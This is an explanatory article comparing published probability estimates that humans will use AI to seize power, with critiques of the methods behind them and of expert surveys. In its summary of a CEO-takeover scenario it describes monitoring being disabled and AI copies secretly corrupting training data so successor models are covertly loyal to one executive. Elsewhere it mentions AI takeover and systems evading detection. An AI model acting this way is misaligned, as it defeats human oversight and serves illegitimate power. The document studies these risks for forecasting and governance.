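An AI-enabled coup cannot happen without AI, so Davidson's 2% must refer to something broader, such as any coup or the collapse of American democracy. If the 10% also refers to this broader event, he thinks AI makes it five times as likely. If the 10% counts only coups that rely on AI, and the ordinary risk is added to it, his total is closer to 12%. The first reading fits his words better, since he offered the 2% as the answer he would have given if he had left AI out.

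He raised his estimate because he expected AI to improve faster and faster, saw no interest in the United States at the time in regulating AI companies, and thought the president was successfully using legal strategies to widen his powers. He also named signs that could change his mind, including the gap between the leading developers and everyone else, how much of the government and army AI has automated, and whether Congress and the courts can see how companies and officials use the most dangerous systems.

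When the host then asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number. He said he would not see a risk over so short a period if AI could not speed up AI research. But AI is much better at coding than at controlling robots, and he couldn't rule out that AI research would be automated within three years, that a few people would control superintelligent systems a year later, and that a seizure of power would follow in the fifth year.

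Davidson does not think the yearly risk is constant, so his 10% over 30 years does not imply the 1.7% over five years that a constant risk would give. In The Cognitive Revolution transcript, he expects a dangerous period that eventually ends. He thinks that if the AI systems that run the economy, the government and the army all protect the balance of power, it could become impossible to overthrow democracy unless most people wanted to. Most of his 10% therefore falls in the transition years, and nobody knows when those will be. For the same reason, his 100-year figure might be only a little higher than his 30-year figure.

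### Objections to multiplying steps

Most debate about this method has concerned misaligned AI takeover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split that risk into six premises, gave each a probability, and initially estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070. He has since raised his estimate to more than 10%. Critics objected to the method as well as the number, and their objections also apply to estimates of human power grabs.

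#### Omitted routes

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps excludes every route that skips one of them, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of the whole outcome. Davidson's two steps describe a company executive who uses secret loyalties. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he distinguishes three broad ways to seize a country. A group might subvert the existing armed forces, a group might build its own military and economic strength until it could overthrow the government, or an elected leader might remove the checks on his power one at a time. In The Cognitive Revolution transcript, he adds that a company with a monopoly on AI labor could turn its wealth into political influence, and that much weaker AI could make both backsliding and ordinary military coups easier. If three independent routes each had a 5% probability, the chance of at least one occurring would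 be about 14%.

A forecaster can answer this by choosing steps that every route has to pass through. The feasibility and attempt steps of 80,000 Hours come close, because no one can use AI to entrench himself unless the technology exists and somebody uses it. The success step does not, as the case of the single country shows. Carlsmith gave critics a similar answer, saying that his last three premises would hold in basically any scenario of the kind he was worried about. He also doubted that cases outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk, which concedes that the total could be about twice his estimate.

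#### Steps that depend on one another

The method does not treat the steps as independent if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, although some critics complain that it does. 80,000 Hours states the condition for the success step, which it describes as the chance of a dictator succeeding, "assuming it's possible and they try." But people find it hard to imagine the condition fully, and often give the figure they would have given without it.

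Davidson's two doubtful steps are a good example. An executive is more likely to attempt a coup if it would work, because he can ask his own AI systems about its prospects. Suppose that the plan would work in 40% of futures, and that an executive would try it in 70% of those but in only 20% of the others. The overall chance of an attempt is then

0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 20% = 40%

so both steps have a 40% probability when considered separately. But the chance that an executive tries and succeeds is 0.40 × 70%, or 28%, not 16%.

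General optimism or pessimism about AI can have the same effect. Someone might find two views of the world equally plausible, a worrying one in which the three 80,000 Hours steps have probabilities of 45%, 45% and 9.5%, and a reassuring one in which they have probabilities of 5%, 5% and 0.5%. Averaging each step separately gives 25%, 25% and 5%, which multiply to 0.31%. The correct method is to multiply the steps within each view and then average the results. The worrying view gives 1.9% and the reassuring view almost nothing, so the average is 0.96%, about three times as much. Averaging each step first gives too low a figure because it ignores that the technology arriving and a dictator trying to use it would be evidence for the worrying view, which should raise the estimated chance of success.

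Dependence can also reduce the risk. A failed coup in one country might persuade others to protect themselves, and Davidson hopes that people will have introduced checks before secret loyalties become possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers a similar hope about misaligned AI, that early systems will misbehave in ways that put everyone on guard. Carlsmith doubts that these warnings would be enough, because recognizing a problem does not solve it. More capable systems would be better at avoiding detection, so warnings might become rarer even though the danger remained. Companies or governments that cared less about the risk might also continue for profit or power, which would put pressure on the cautious ones to follow. He compares this with climate change, which remains unsolved even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

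If those doubts also apply to coups, a plot that has gone undetected for some time is more likely to succeed than it was at the start, because the oversight that should have stopped it has already failed once.

#### Too many steps

Splitting almost any event into enough steps can make it look improbable. Ten steps at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and ten at 80% only 11%. People are reluctant to say 99% even when a step is nearly certain, so each additional step tends to lower the total slightly more than it should. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

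The usual reply is that a single overall guess can be too high, because a vivid story about a coup can seem likely to a listener who does not notice how many things have to go right. Some forecasters split up geopolitical questions for this reason. Carlsmith responded to the criticism of multiplying steps by adding a version of his argument with fewer premises. This is a sensible test, because if a forecaster's answer changes a lot when two steps are merged, at least one of the answers is wrong.

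The objection has little force against an estimate that multiplies only two or three steps. The bigger risk with these estimates is that a single step combines several. The 5% success figure from 80,000 Hours covers both gaining a decisive advantage and keeping it indefinitely. Someone asked about each part separately might say 40% for gaining the advantage, given that a serious attempt is under way, and 40% for keeping it. Success would then be 16% and the total 1%, more than three times the published result. Splitting a step can raise an estimate as well as lower it, depending on whether people find the parts more believable than the whole.

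When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest values he found reasonable for each premise, his total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The 80,000 Hours estimate is no more robust. It gives a risk of 0.01% with 10% for feasibility, 10% for an attempt and 1% for success, and 14% with 75%, 75% and 25%.

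## Other personal figures, and organizations that give none

Few people besides Davidson have published a probability that humans will use AI to seize power. The clearest of these estimates comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Most other figures quoted on the subject cover everything that might go wrong with AI, so readers can infer very little from them about power grabs.

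### A chief executive as dictator

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Alex Kastner that AI Futures Project published in October 2025, gives the team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takeover happens. The guesses range from 2% to 20%. Kastner does not give each person's guess or a time horizon. It is also unclear how much of the world the dictator would rule. Kastner introduces the estimate by calling it plausible that an executive becomes "effectively dictator of the world," but the executive in his story shares Earth and space with China.

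The story begins in July 2027 at an imaginary company called OpenBrain, where AI systems do most of the research. The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a system that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. On the pretext of hunting for spies, he gets the last permissions he needs from a few submissive employees and has monitoring switched off. Copies of the system then corrupt the training data so that the next generation is secretly loyal to him by the time a government oversight committee arrives.

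During 2028 the government merges rival projects into OpenBrain. The AI writes the executive's speeches, tilts social media in his favor and sabotages his rivals. He eventually replaces the president's advisers with people loyal to him. He could stage a coup but doesn't, because the president remains in office without real power. This ending would count as extreme power concentration but might not count as an AI-enabled coup, so the team's range and Davidson's 10% cover different sets of events.

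Kastner's story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. He admits that the first two are in tension, since people who can't tell which goals an AI has will struggle to give it the right ones. But the 2% to 20% estimate is conditional only on there being no AI takeover, so it should already allow for the chance that the story's assumptions fail.

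To get an unconditional probability, a reader has to multiply the range by the chance that AI does not take over:

| Chance of an AI takeover | The team's lowest guess becomes | The team's highest guess becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 6% |

These products leave out futures in which an executive becomes dictator and his AI later turns on him.

The condition that AI does not take over also covers very different futures. Alignment might turn out to be easy, which would make an executive's plot easier too. Governments might coordinate a slowdown to solve a hard alignment problem, and Kastner thinks an executive would then be less likely to succeed, since officials would probably be watching the companies closely. Or AI might never become powerful enough for anyone to seize power with it. Two members of the team could agree about the danger in each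 future and still give different answers because they disagree about how likely each future is.

The range covers only power grabs by a lone chief executive. The team says the probability is larger if it includes a small group, and Kastner adds that the usurper could be the head of state of the United States or China. The team's estimate for all human power grabs must therefore be higher, though the team doesn't say by how much.

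#### How much could a loyal AI help?

In the online discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter doubted that subtle media manipulation could multiply an executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than ten. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a probability of 0.1% to about 1%, and a probability of 1% to about 9%. To reach an even chance, the executive would need about a 9% chance without any secret loyalty, and the commenter thought the starting probability was far too small for that.

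After learning that the AI in the story is meant to be vastly better than any human at politics, the commenter came to think that the manipulation would be more likely than not to succeed. The commenter and Kastner still disagreed about weaker systems. Kastner thought that an AI only as good as the best human politicians would have a good chance, because it would know what everyone wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way on behalf of a man who already had power and prestige. The commenter compared such a system to TikTok, which in their view could never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power without the losers noticing. No direct evidence settles this, and someone who agrees with Kastner has reason to choose a number nearer 20% than 2%.

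### Why a total risk figure is not an estimate of power concentration

People often ask AI researchers for their "P(doom)," the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The term has no standard definition, and a speaker may include human power grabs, exclude them, or not have thought about them.

#### Christiano's 46%

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published an unusually detailed breakdown in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete, so the ten years have no fixed starting date. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the parts:

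| Part of the total | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity messes up its future in some other way during a period of rapid technological change | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Human power grabs belong mainly in the last part, the 15%, for which Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments. He does not subdivide this figure, just as Ord does not subdivide his row for other human-caused risks. Nothing Christiano wrote supports dividing the 15% equally among the three examples, which would give 5% for dystopia, and his list of examples is open-ended.

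The 15% is also not an upper limit on his estimate of extreme power concentration. If a struggle for power led to a war that killed most people, it would fall under the 9%. A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then ended might not count toward the 46% at all, because it would not be irreversible. A commenter raises this possibility in the discussion of the graphics, arguing that if one immortal person held all political power, whether the damage was permanent would depend on that person's psychology. Such a world would not be a good future, but it might not be irreversibly ruined.

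Christiano's breakdown supports an upper limit of 15% on the probability of a permanent dystopia that involves neither an AI takeover nor the deaths of most people. Treating the 46% as his estimate of the danger from would-be dictators would overstate the probability of that outcome at least threefold.

Futurism reported that on the *Bankless* podcast the same man put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10% to 20%. His breakdown gives an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover within the ten years. His figures of 10%, 22% and 46% measure different things, so the differences between them don't show that he changed his mind. None of them is an estimate of the risk from a human dictator.

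#### Kokotajlo's 70%

In July 2026, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong. Hamamoto (2026) summarizes the interview from a transcript in a company blog post, *Don't misread what the 70% means*. According to the post, the figure refers to a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and extinction is only one of the possible results. Kokotajlo's median date for superintelligence was 2029, but he said it might take around ten years.

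Kokotajlo treated rule by a few humans as a separate worry. He compared advanced AI to an army of copies owned by a company, and thought that whoever controlled the army could easily become an oligarch in practice, even if the AI obeyed every instruction. On Hamamoto's account, such a future therefore belongs in the remaining 30%, so "not horribly wrong" can include futures in which a few people hold power.

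For someone with this view, a higher P(doom) can mean a lower estimate for human power grabs, because a likelier AI takeover leaves fewer futures in which humans hold power. If Kokotajlo's 70% is his probability of an AI takeover, then even the highest guess in his team's range gives only a 6% chance of an executive becoming dictator without an AI takeover. The 6% is not his estimate, because the calculation combines guesses published nine months apart and his own guess within the range is not public. But it shows that his 70% cannot be used as an estimate for human power grabs.

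In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go very badly. The figure isn't broken down by type of outcome. It is an upper limit on his probability of a human seizure of power only if he counts every such seizure, even a mild or temporary dictatorship, as very bad.

### Organizations that give no number

80,000 Hours writes in its article on extreme power concentration that the probability is "high enough to be very concerning" but that the outcome is far from guaranteed. The article cites estimates for several developments that might contribute. The AI researchers it cites gave about a 20% chance that all labor would be automated before 2050 and a median 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully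 autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. The article gives no estimate for the steps between these developments and extreme power concentration, such as whether someone would use the technology to seize power and whether courts, voters and rivals would stop them.

80,000 Hours doesn't object to rough numbers in general, since it published 0.3% for stable totalitarianism. Extreme power concentration should be at least that likely over the same century, because a ruler with the decisive advantage required by the last step of that calculation would presumably make the important decisions about the future. This lower limit is weak, since the probability could be 1% or 40%, and "very concerning" would fit either. 80,000 Hours also ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, partly because of its scale. Readers can't fully check this ranking without knowing how likely the organization thinks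 the problem is.

In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar calls her article an interim overview and says there is not yet a consensus way of thinking about the risk. Some people worry about one ruler or a handful, others about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some fear deliberate power grabs, while others expect economic forces to concentrate power even if nobody plans it. Those who fear a power grab disagree about whether a chief executive or a head of state is the greater danger. A probability estimate would mean something different for each of these groups, which is a good reason to settle the definition first, but someone could still choose one definition and give an estimate for that.

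Hadshar told Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in a December 2025 interview that she would not be very worried about extreme power concentration if AI stopped improving. When Qureshi asked how likely the concentration was to be irreversible, Hadshar suggested that, besides the lack of rivals, which Caplan had stressed, one cause might be several powers using AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources among themselves. She wasn't sure this would be technically possible.

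The summary of Forethought's 2025 report also gives no probability. In it, Davidson and colleagues write of "a significant risk" of AI-enabled coups, especially if one project is far ahead or if armies deploy fully autonomous systems. Davidson's 10% is his personal view, not a finding of the report.

### Reasons for and against publishing rough numbers

Christiano defended his figures as a way to quantify and communicate his beliefs, and said he was not claiming to have a calibrated model that produced them. He published the breakdown largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. That is a good reason to publish one, since people will repeat a single number anyway and the breakdown at least lets others see what it covers.

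He also said that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Only one figure was related to his job, the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, which is part of the 22%. He did not recommend that anyone defer to that figure, and still less to the others, such as the separate 15% that includes permanent dystopia.

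One person who replied to Christiano with similar estimates thought the similarity mostly reflected how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this area, rather than confirming the estimates. They said they rarely found it useful to produce such probabilities. Two people with little evidence may both choose something like 15% because it sounds worrying without sounding certain.

Ranges can also mislead. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a critic argued that readers who don't know the actual estimates anchor on the lowest number in a range. The critic's example was a 2017 summary in which 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%, although, by the critic's account, more than 80% of specialists thought the probability was above 10%. The AI Futures range could mislead in the same way, because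 a reader may remember only "as low as 2%", which is the view of the least worried member of a small team.

Hamamoto objects that people repeat a number without its definition. Kokotajlo explained during the interview that he did not mean extinction, but the episode's title gave the 70% without that explanation. 80,000 Hours raises a separate concern about power concentration, warning that drawing attention to the risk could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize power before the others do. It doesn't offer this as its reason for withholding a number, and the warning applies to its own article too. But a high published probability could add to the fear that starts such a scramble, especially if readers mistook a personal guess for a measurement.

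## The MIT expert panel on power centralization by 2030

In autumn 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel is the largest to have estimated the risk of AI-enabled power concentration. On average, the experts gave an 18% chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new about AI risks, and 11% if they took practical steps.

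Both figures are higher than Davidson's 10% for a coup in the United States, although his covers 30 years and the experts' cover only five. The experts answered a different question, so their higher figures don't mean that they were more worried than Davidson. Under the study's definition, a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, but a coup in a single country may not.

### The experts and the three rounds

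The researchers invited people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional contacts, as well as colleagues nominated by participants. Of these 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as a post at an AI research lab or a policy institute, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk.

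The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Almost half worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than other specialists, and that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting. In earlier studies, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

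The three rounds of this Delphi study took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous comments. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues, and the comments let someone who had misread a definition notice the mistake. In total, 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds. The survey automatically filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

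It is unclear how much the discussion changed the estimate for power centralization. The paper gives no round-by-round figures for this risk, although the researchers have made their data public. Its example of the feedback on severity comes from the third round only, so experts may have seen one another's severity ratings just once. The researchers set a test of consensus for the questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not for severity.

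### What the experts had to estimate

The full name of the risk is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits." The survey defined it as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups," especially those that own powerful AI systems or have access to them, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality." The definition does not mention governments, elections or coups. Read strictly, it excludes a dictator who shares AI wealth equally, because his rule would not increase inequality.

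For each risk, experts judged how much harm it would cause over five years, using five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers described each level in ten areas of harm. The top two levels look like this in the areas that matter most here:

| Area of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 1 million | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence |
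| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Democratic norms | Democratic institutions break down and authoritarians take over | Democracy collapses globally, or authoritarian rule becomes locked in |
| Privacy | A breach affecting over a million people, up to widespread surveillance | A total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |

The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

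Each expert gave answers for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short because they thought a specific budget would anchor experts on a number that meant little to them. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

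Both results are therefore conditional probabilities. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out all others would estimate the unconditional probability at 14.5%. But governments might do far more than the pragmatic scenario assumes, or they might weaken the rules they already have.

### From points to a probability

Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Eighty of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralization, so the 18% comes from about 80 people. Each of them distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who gave the catastrophic level 15 points thought there was a 15% chance of catastrophe. The researchers then averaged the points the experts gave that level.

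The project's chart page, MIT's *Delphi findings*, instead describes its bars as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic." That would be a different result, because if 18% of experts had picked catastrophe as the most likely outcome, the other 82% might still have thought it quite possible or ruled it out.

The 95% confidence interval around the 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. It shows how much the mean might change with another sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, but a rough calculation can. An interval 12.7 points wide implies a standard error of about 12.7 / 3.92, or 3.2 points. If all 80 experts answered, the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers lie from the mean, was about

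3.24 × √80 = 29 points

Because estimates can't fall below 0%, a mean of 18% with a standard deviation this large implies many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, if 64 experts had said 3.5% and 16 had said 76%, the mean would be 18% and the standard deviation 29 points. The real answers were surely more varied, but the median was probably well below 18%. The researchers also report that experts still differed sharply over how much probability to assign to catastrophe, and that power centralization was among the risks with more disagreement.

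The experts' average severity score for power centralization was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest of the 24 risks. The top three each scored 3.49, a negligible difference. The researchers also asked all 272 experts, whatever their expertise, to choose up to three risks that worried them most. Power centralization came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%. Choosing three risks at random would have given each one 12.5% on average. Power centralization's high rank therefore doesn't depend only on specialists in that risk.

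The following table compares power centralization with four other risks for which the paper gives the chance of catastrophe in both scenarios:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 56% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 57% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 53% |
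| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 42% |

The experts expected mitigations to remove about two-fifths of the risk from power centralization, slightly less than for weapons and much less than for competition. Power centralization was one of five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

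### Why experts expected the risk to persist

One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are often in the best position to profit from it. Their advantage then reinforces itself, and technical measures alone can't easily reverse it. The researchers found similar reasoning in other comments, including economies of scale in computing power, the head start from having the best models, and the way commercial and political power strengthen each other.

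Another expert estimated that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of the index's value, and that their share has roughly quadrupled in five years. The expert thought that only regulation on an unprecedented scale could reverse this trend, unless it is a bubble. A third expert expected large AI companies to squeeze out new ones by controlling computing power and distribution. This expert thought pragmatic mitigations would do little to prevent this because they "target safety, not competition," and antitrust cases move slowly.

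The panel held AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with nearly all of the risks. But the researchers also argue that a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors, and that developers have reason to press governments for weaker rules. The two groups that are supposed to restrain each other could therefore both fail. The researchers cite the argument that AI could weaken strikes, consumer choice and voting, which resembles Davidson and colleagues' point about soldiers and officials.

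These are good reasons to expect AI companies to stay rich and dominant, but weaker reasons to expect a political catastrophe by 2030. A few companies can dominate a stock index while voters continue to replace governments, and none of these comments explains how market power would turn into control of a state within five years.

### Catastrophe without a coup

The experts' comments suggest that many of them had economic harm in mind. The researchers published five comments on power centralization, chosen partly because they reflected views that several experts shared. Four concern the stock market, the gap between rich and poor countries, rising house prices if AI companies buy up property, and investors' losses when new AI companies fail. The fifth describes the three biggest AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. It comes closest to describing a coup or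 the end of elections, but none of the five describes either.

The expert who commented on failing start-ups estimated that the losses could come to between $100 million and $10 billion, and so rated them severe. Losses ten times the upper figure, or $100 billion, would count as a catastrophe on the same scale, even if nobody lost any political rights.

An expert who rated the separate risk of inequality and unemployment noted that losses could meet the threshold even in a future that goes well for society overall. For example, a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. Because the scale counts losses without subtracting gains, a change that made most people richer could still be rated a catastrophe. For power centralization, it is also unclear whether a transfer of money from one group to another counts as a loss.

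The threshold is also low compared with the world economy. A $100 billion loss over five years is less than 0.1% of a single year's world output, which is more than $100 trillion. Several experts rating cyberattacks, fraud and false information wrote that the damage already exceeds the catastrophic level, which they gave as $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years).

### A coup without a catastrophe

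The scale can also leave out the events that Davidson and Kastner describe. In the row for democratic norms, an authoritarian takeover is severe, and only a global collapse of democracy or an authoritarian lock-in is catastrophic. A coup in one country would therefore be catastrophic in that row only if the new regime could not be removed. It might still be catastrophic in another row, since a coup in the United States could easily cost $100 billion, and a government that built a total surveillance state would meet the privacy threshold.

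Experts may also have counted a coup under a risk other than power centralization. The survey's definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion and political strategy, and its definition of weapons and cyberattacks includes autonomous weapons. MIT's Sloan School of Management lists centralizing power among the ways advanced capabilities could cause mass harm. An expert who imagined a president seizing power with an army of robots could reasonably have put that scenario under any of the three risks.

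The 18% is thus neither an upper nor a lower limit on the panel's estimate of an AI-enabled coup. It is closer to an upper limit on the estimate for a worldwide authoritarian lock-in by 2030, since any such lock-in would count as catastrophic, although experts may have counted some of that danger under other risks. If lock-in accounted for a tenth of the points experts gave to catastrophe, its probability would be 1.8%, and if it accounted for half, 9%. The researchers did not ask experts to divide their points by area of harm, so its actual share is unknown.

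They concede that the outcomes they describe as catastrophic may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as more than 100 million deaths, not one million. For readers who care mainly about lasting dictatorship, the 18% is a mixture of outcomes that differ enormously in importance.

### Why every risk exceeded 5%

Even with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The list includes toxic content, AI that works less well for some groups of people, and a lack of transparency in AI systems. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

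1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

The researchers warn against this kind of calculation because they did not ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The same event could also count under several risks. One expert wrote that a lack of transparency has no meaningful effect on society by itself, but gave it a small chance of causing harm because it could contribute to other risks.

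The response scale may also have raised the figures. Experiments have shown that the scale alone can shift people's answers to questions about small probabilities. An expert with no firm view who spread the 100 points evenly across the five levels would have given catastrophe 20%. Leaving a few points at every level can also feel cautious. A few high answers could raise the mean even for a risk that most experts thought harmless.

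The reductions experts made for mitigations may also partly reflect habit. One expert, rating the risk that people rely on AI too much, noticed that their estimate fell by about five percentage points between the scenarios and wondered how much cognitive bias lay behind such round numbers. The average severity score fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for all 24 risks, a narrow range for dangers as different as cyberwarfare and the carbon footprint of data centers.

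The experts distinguished between risks, however. Under business as usual, six risks had estimated probabilities below 10%, and the highest was over 20%. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a scale that pushes all the answers up can leave the order much the same.

The researchers defend the percentages as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude." This is a weak test, because 1.8% is within an order of magnitude of 18%. The platform question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses from AI of any kind, so it can't be used to check the estimate for power centralization. They also mention forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so both sets of figures could be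 right.

On the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers write that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. The paper is more cautious, describing the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warning that small changes to the descriptions of harm could move a risk across the 10% line. This especially applies to power centralization, which is at only 11% with mitigations.

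### An objection about AI's share of the risk

Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 June 2026. Six days later, a commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied to Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* and asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the risks at all, and experts might simply associate AI with every risk because it is becoming part of almost everything.

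The researchers had not replied to his comment by late July. They had also posted *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* on LessWrong, a related discussion site, where it had no comments by late August.

The survey's wording only partly answers Grilo's point. Only "AI-driven" power centralization counts, so experts should have left out any that would have happened without AI, but they may not have done this consistently. One expert, commenting on AI that works less well for some groups, asked whether harm meant the total amount or the difference from a world without AI. Another described environmental damage as a risk that was already severe before AI added to it. The problem is at least as serious for power centralization, because wealth was becoming more concentrated and some democracies were weakening long before current AI.

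Comparing the two scenarios doesn't isolate AI's contribution either, because AI continues to spread in both. Suppose an expert thinks catastrophic concentration has a 15% chance of happening by 2030 without AI and an 18% chance with it. An answer of 18% in the survey would look like a warning about AI even though AI added only three points. Davidson was clearer in his interview for the Future of Life Institute, where he gave one figure for existing political trends alone and another that included AI. The researchers could settle Grilo's question by asking the same experts for the probability of each catastrophe from any cause, and then for its probability if AI stopped improving.

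## Surveys that ask about concern or relative likelihood

The MIT researchers asked experts for probabilities, although the event was vague. Results from other surveys about AI and power also come as percentages, but the questions were different. In some, researchers asked how much concern a development deserves. In another, they told respondents to assume that AI had already caused a catastrophe and asked how likely each of several causes was.

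A researcher might give a 4% chance that AI causes a permanent catastrophe this century, and think that a quarter of this risk comes from people using AI to seize power. Her probability of a catastrophic power grab would then be 4% × 25%, or 1%. Asked how concerned she is about one, she may well choose the strongest answer, because she thinks it would be terrible. If she did, a hundred people who shared her views and answered the same way would produce 100% in a survey about concern, 25% in a survey about causes and 1% in a survey about probability.

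### Dividing up an assumed catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. Most worked at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and some worked independently. Seventy-five (56%) replied, and Clarke and colleagues published a summary in 2021.

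They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
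| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence |
| War | Humans fight a war that AI has made worse, and it would not have been a catastrophe without AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, other than in a war that AI brought about |
| Other | Anything else |

The survey's definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including one in which people survive but permanently fall far short of their potential. Like Ord's definition, it therefore included a permanent worldwide dictatorship but not a coup whose effects stayed within one country. One reader of the summary noted that it also seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would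 have prevented. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that respondents might not have understood this.

The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other." These medians add up to at most 82.5%, since medians don't have to total 100% even when each respondent's shares do. The mean shares were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other."

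Although the scenarios had similar medians, few of the researchers considered them all about equally likely. Almost nine in ten respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of the scenarios, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and for other scenarios it covered up to 31 percentage points. Depending on the scenario, answers were on average 9 to 18 points from the mean. Under complete polarization, with six equal groups each certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points, so the actual distances were about a third to two-thirds of that.

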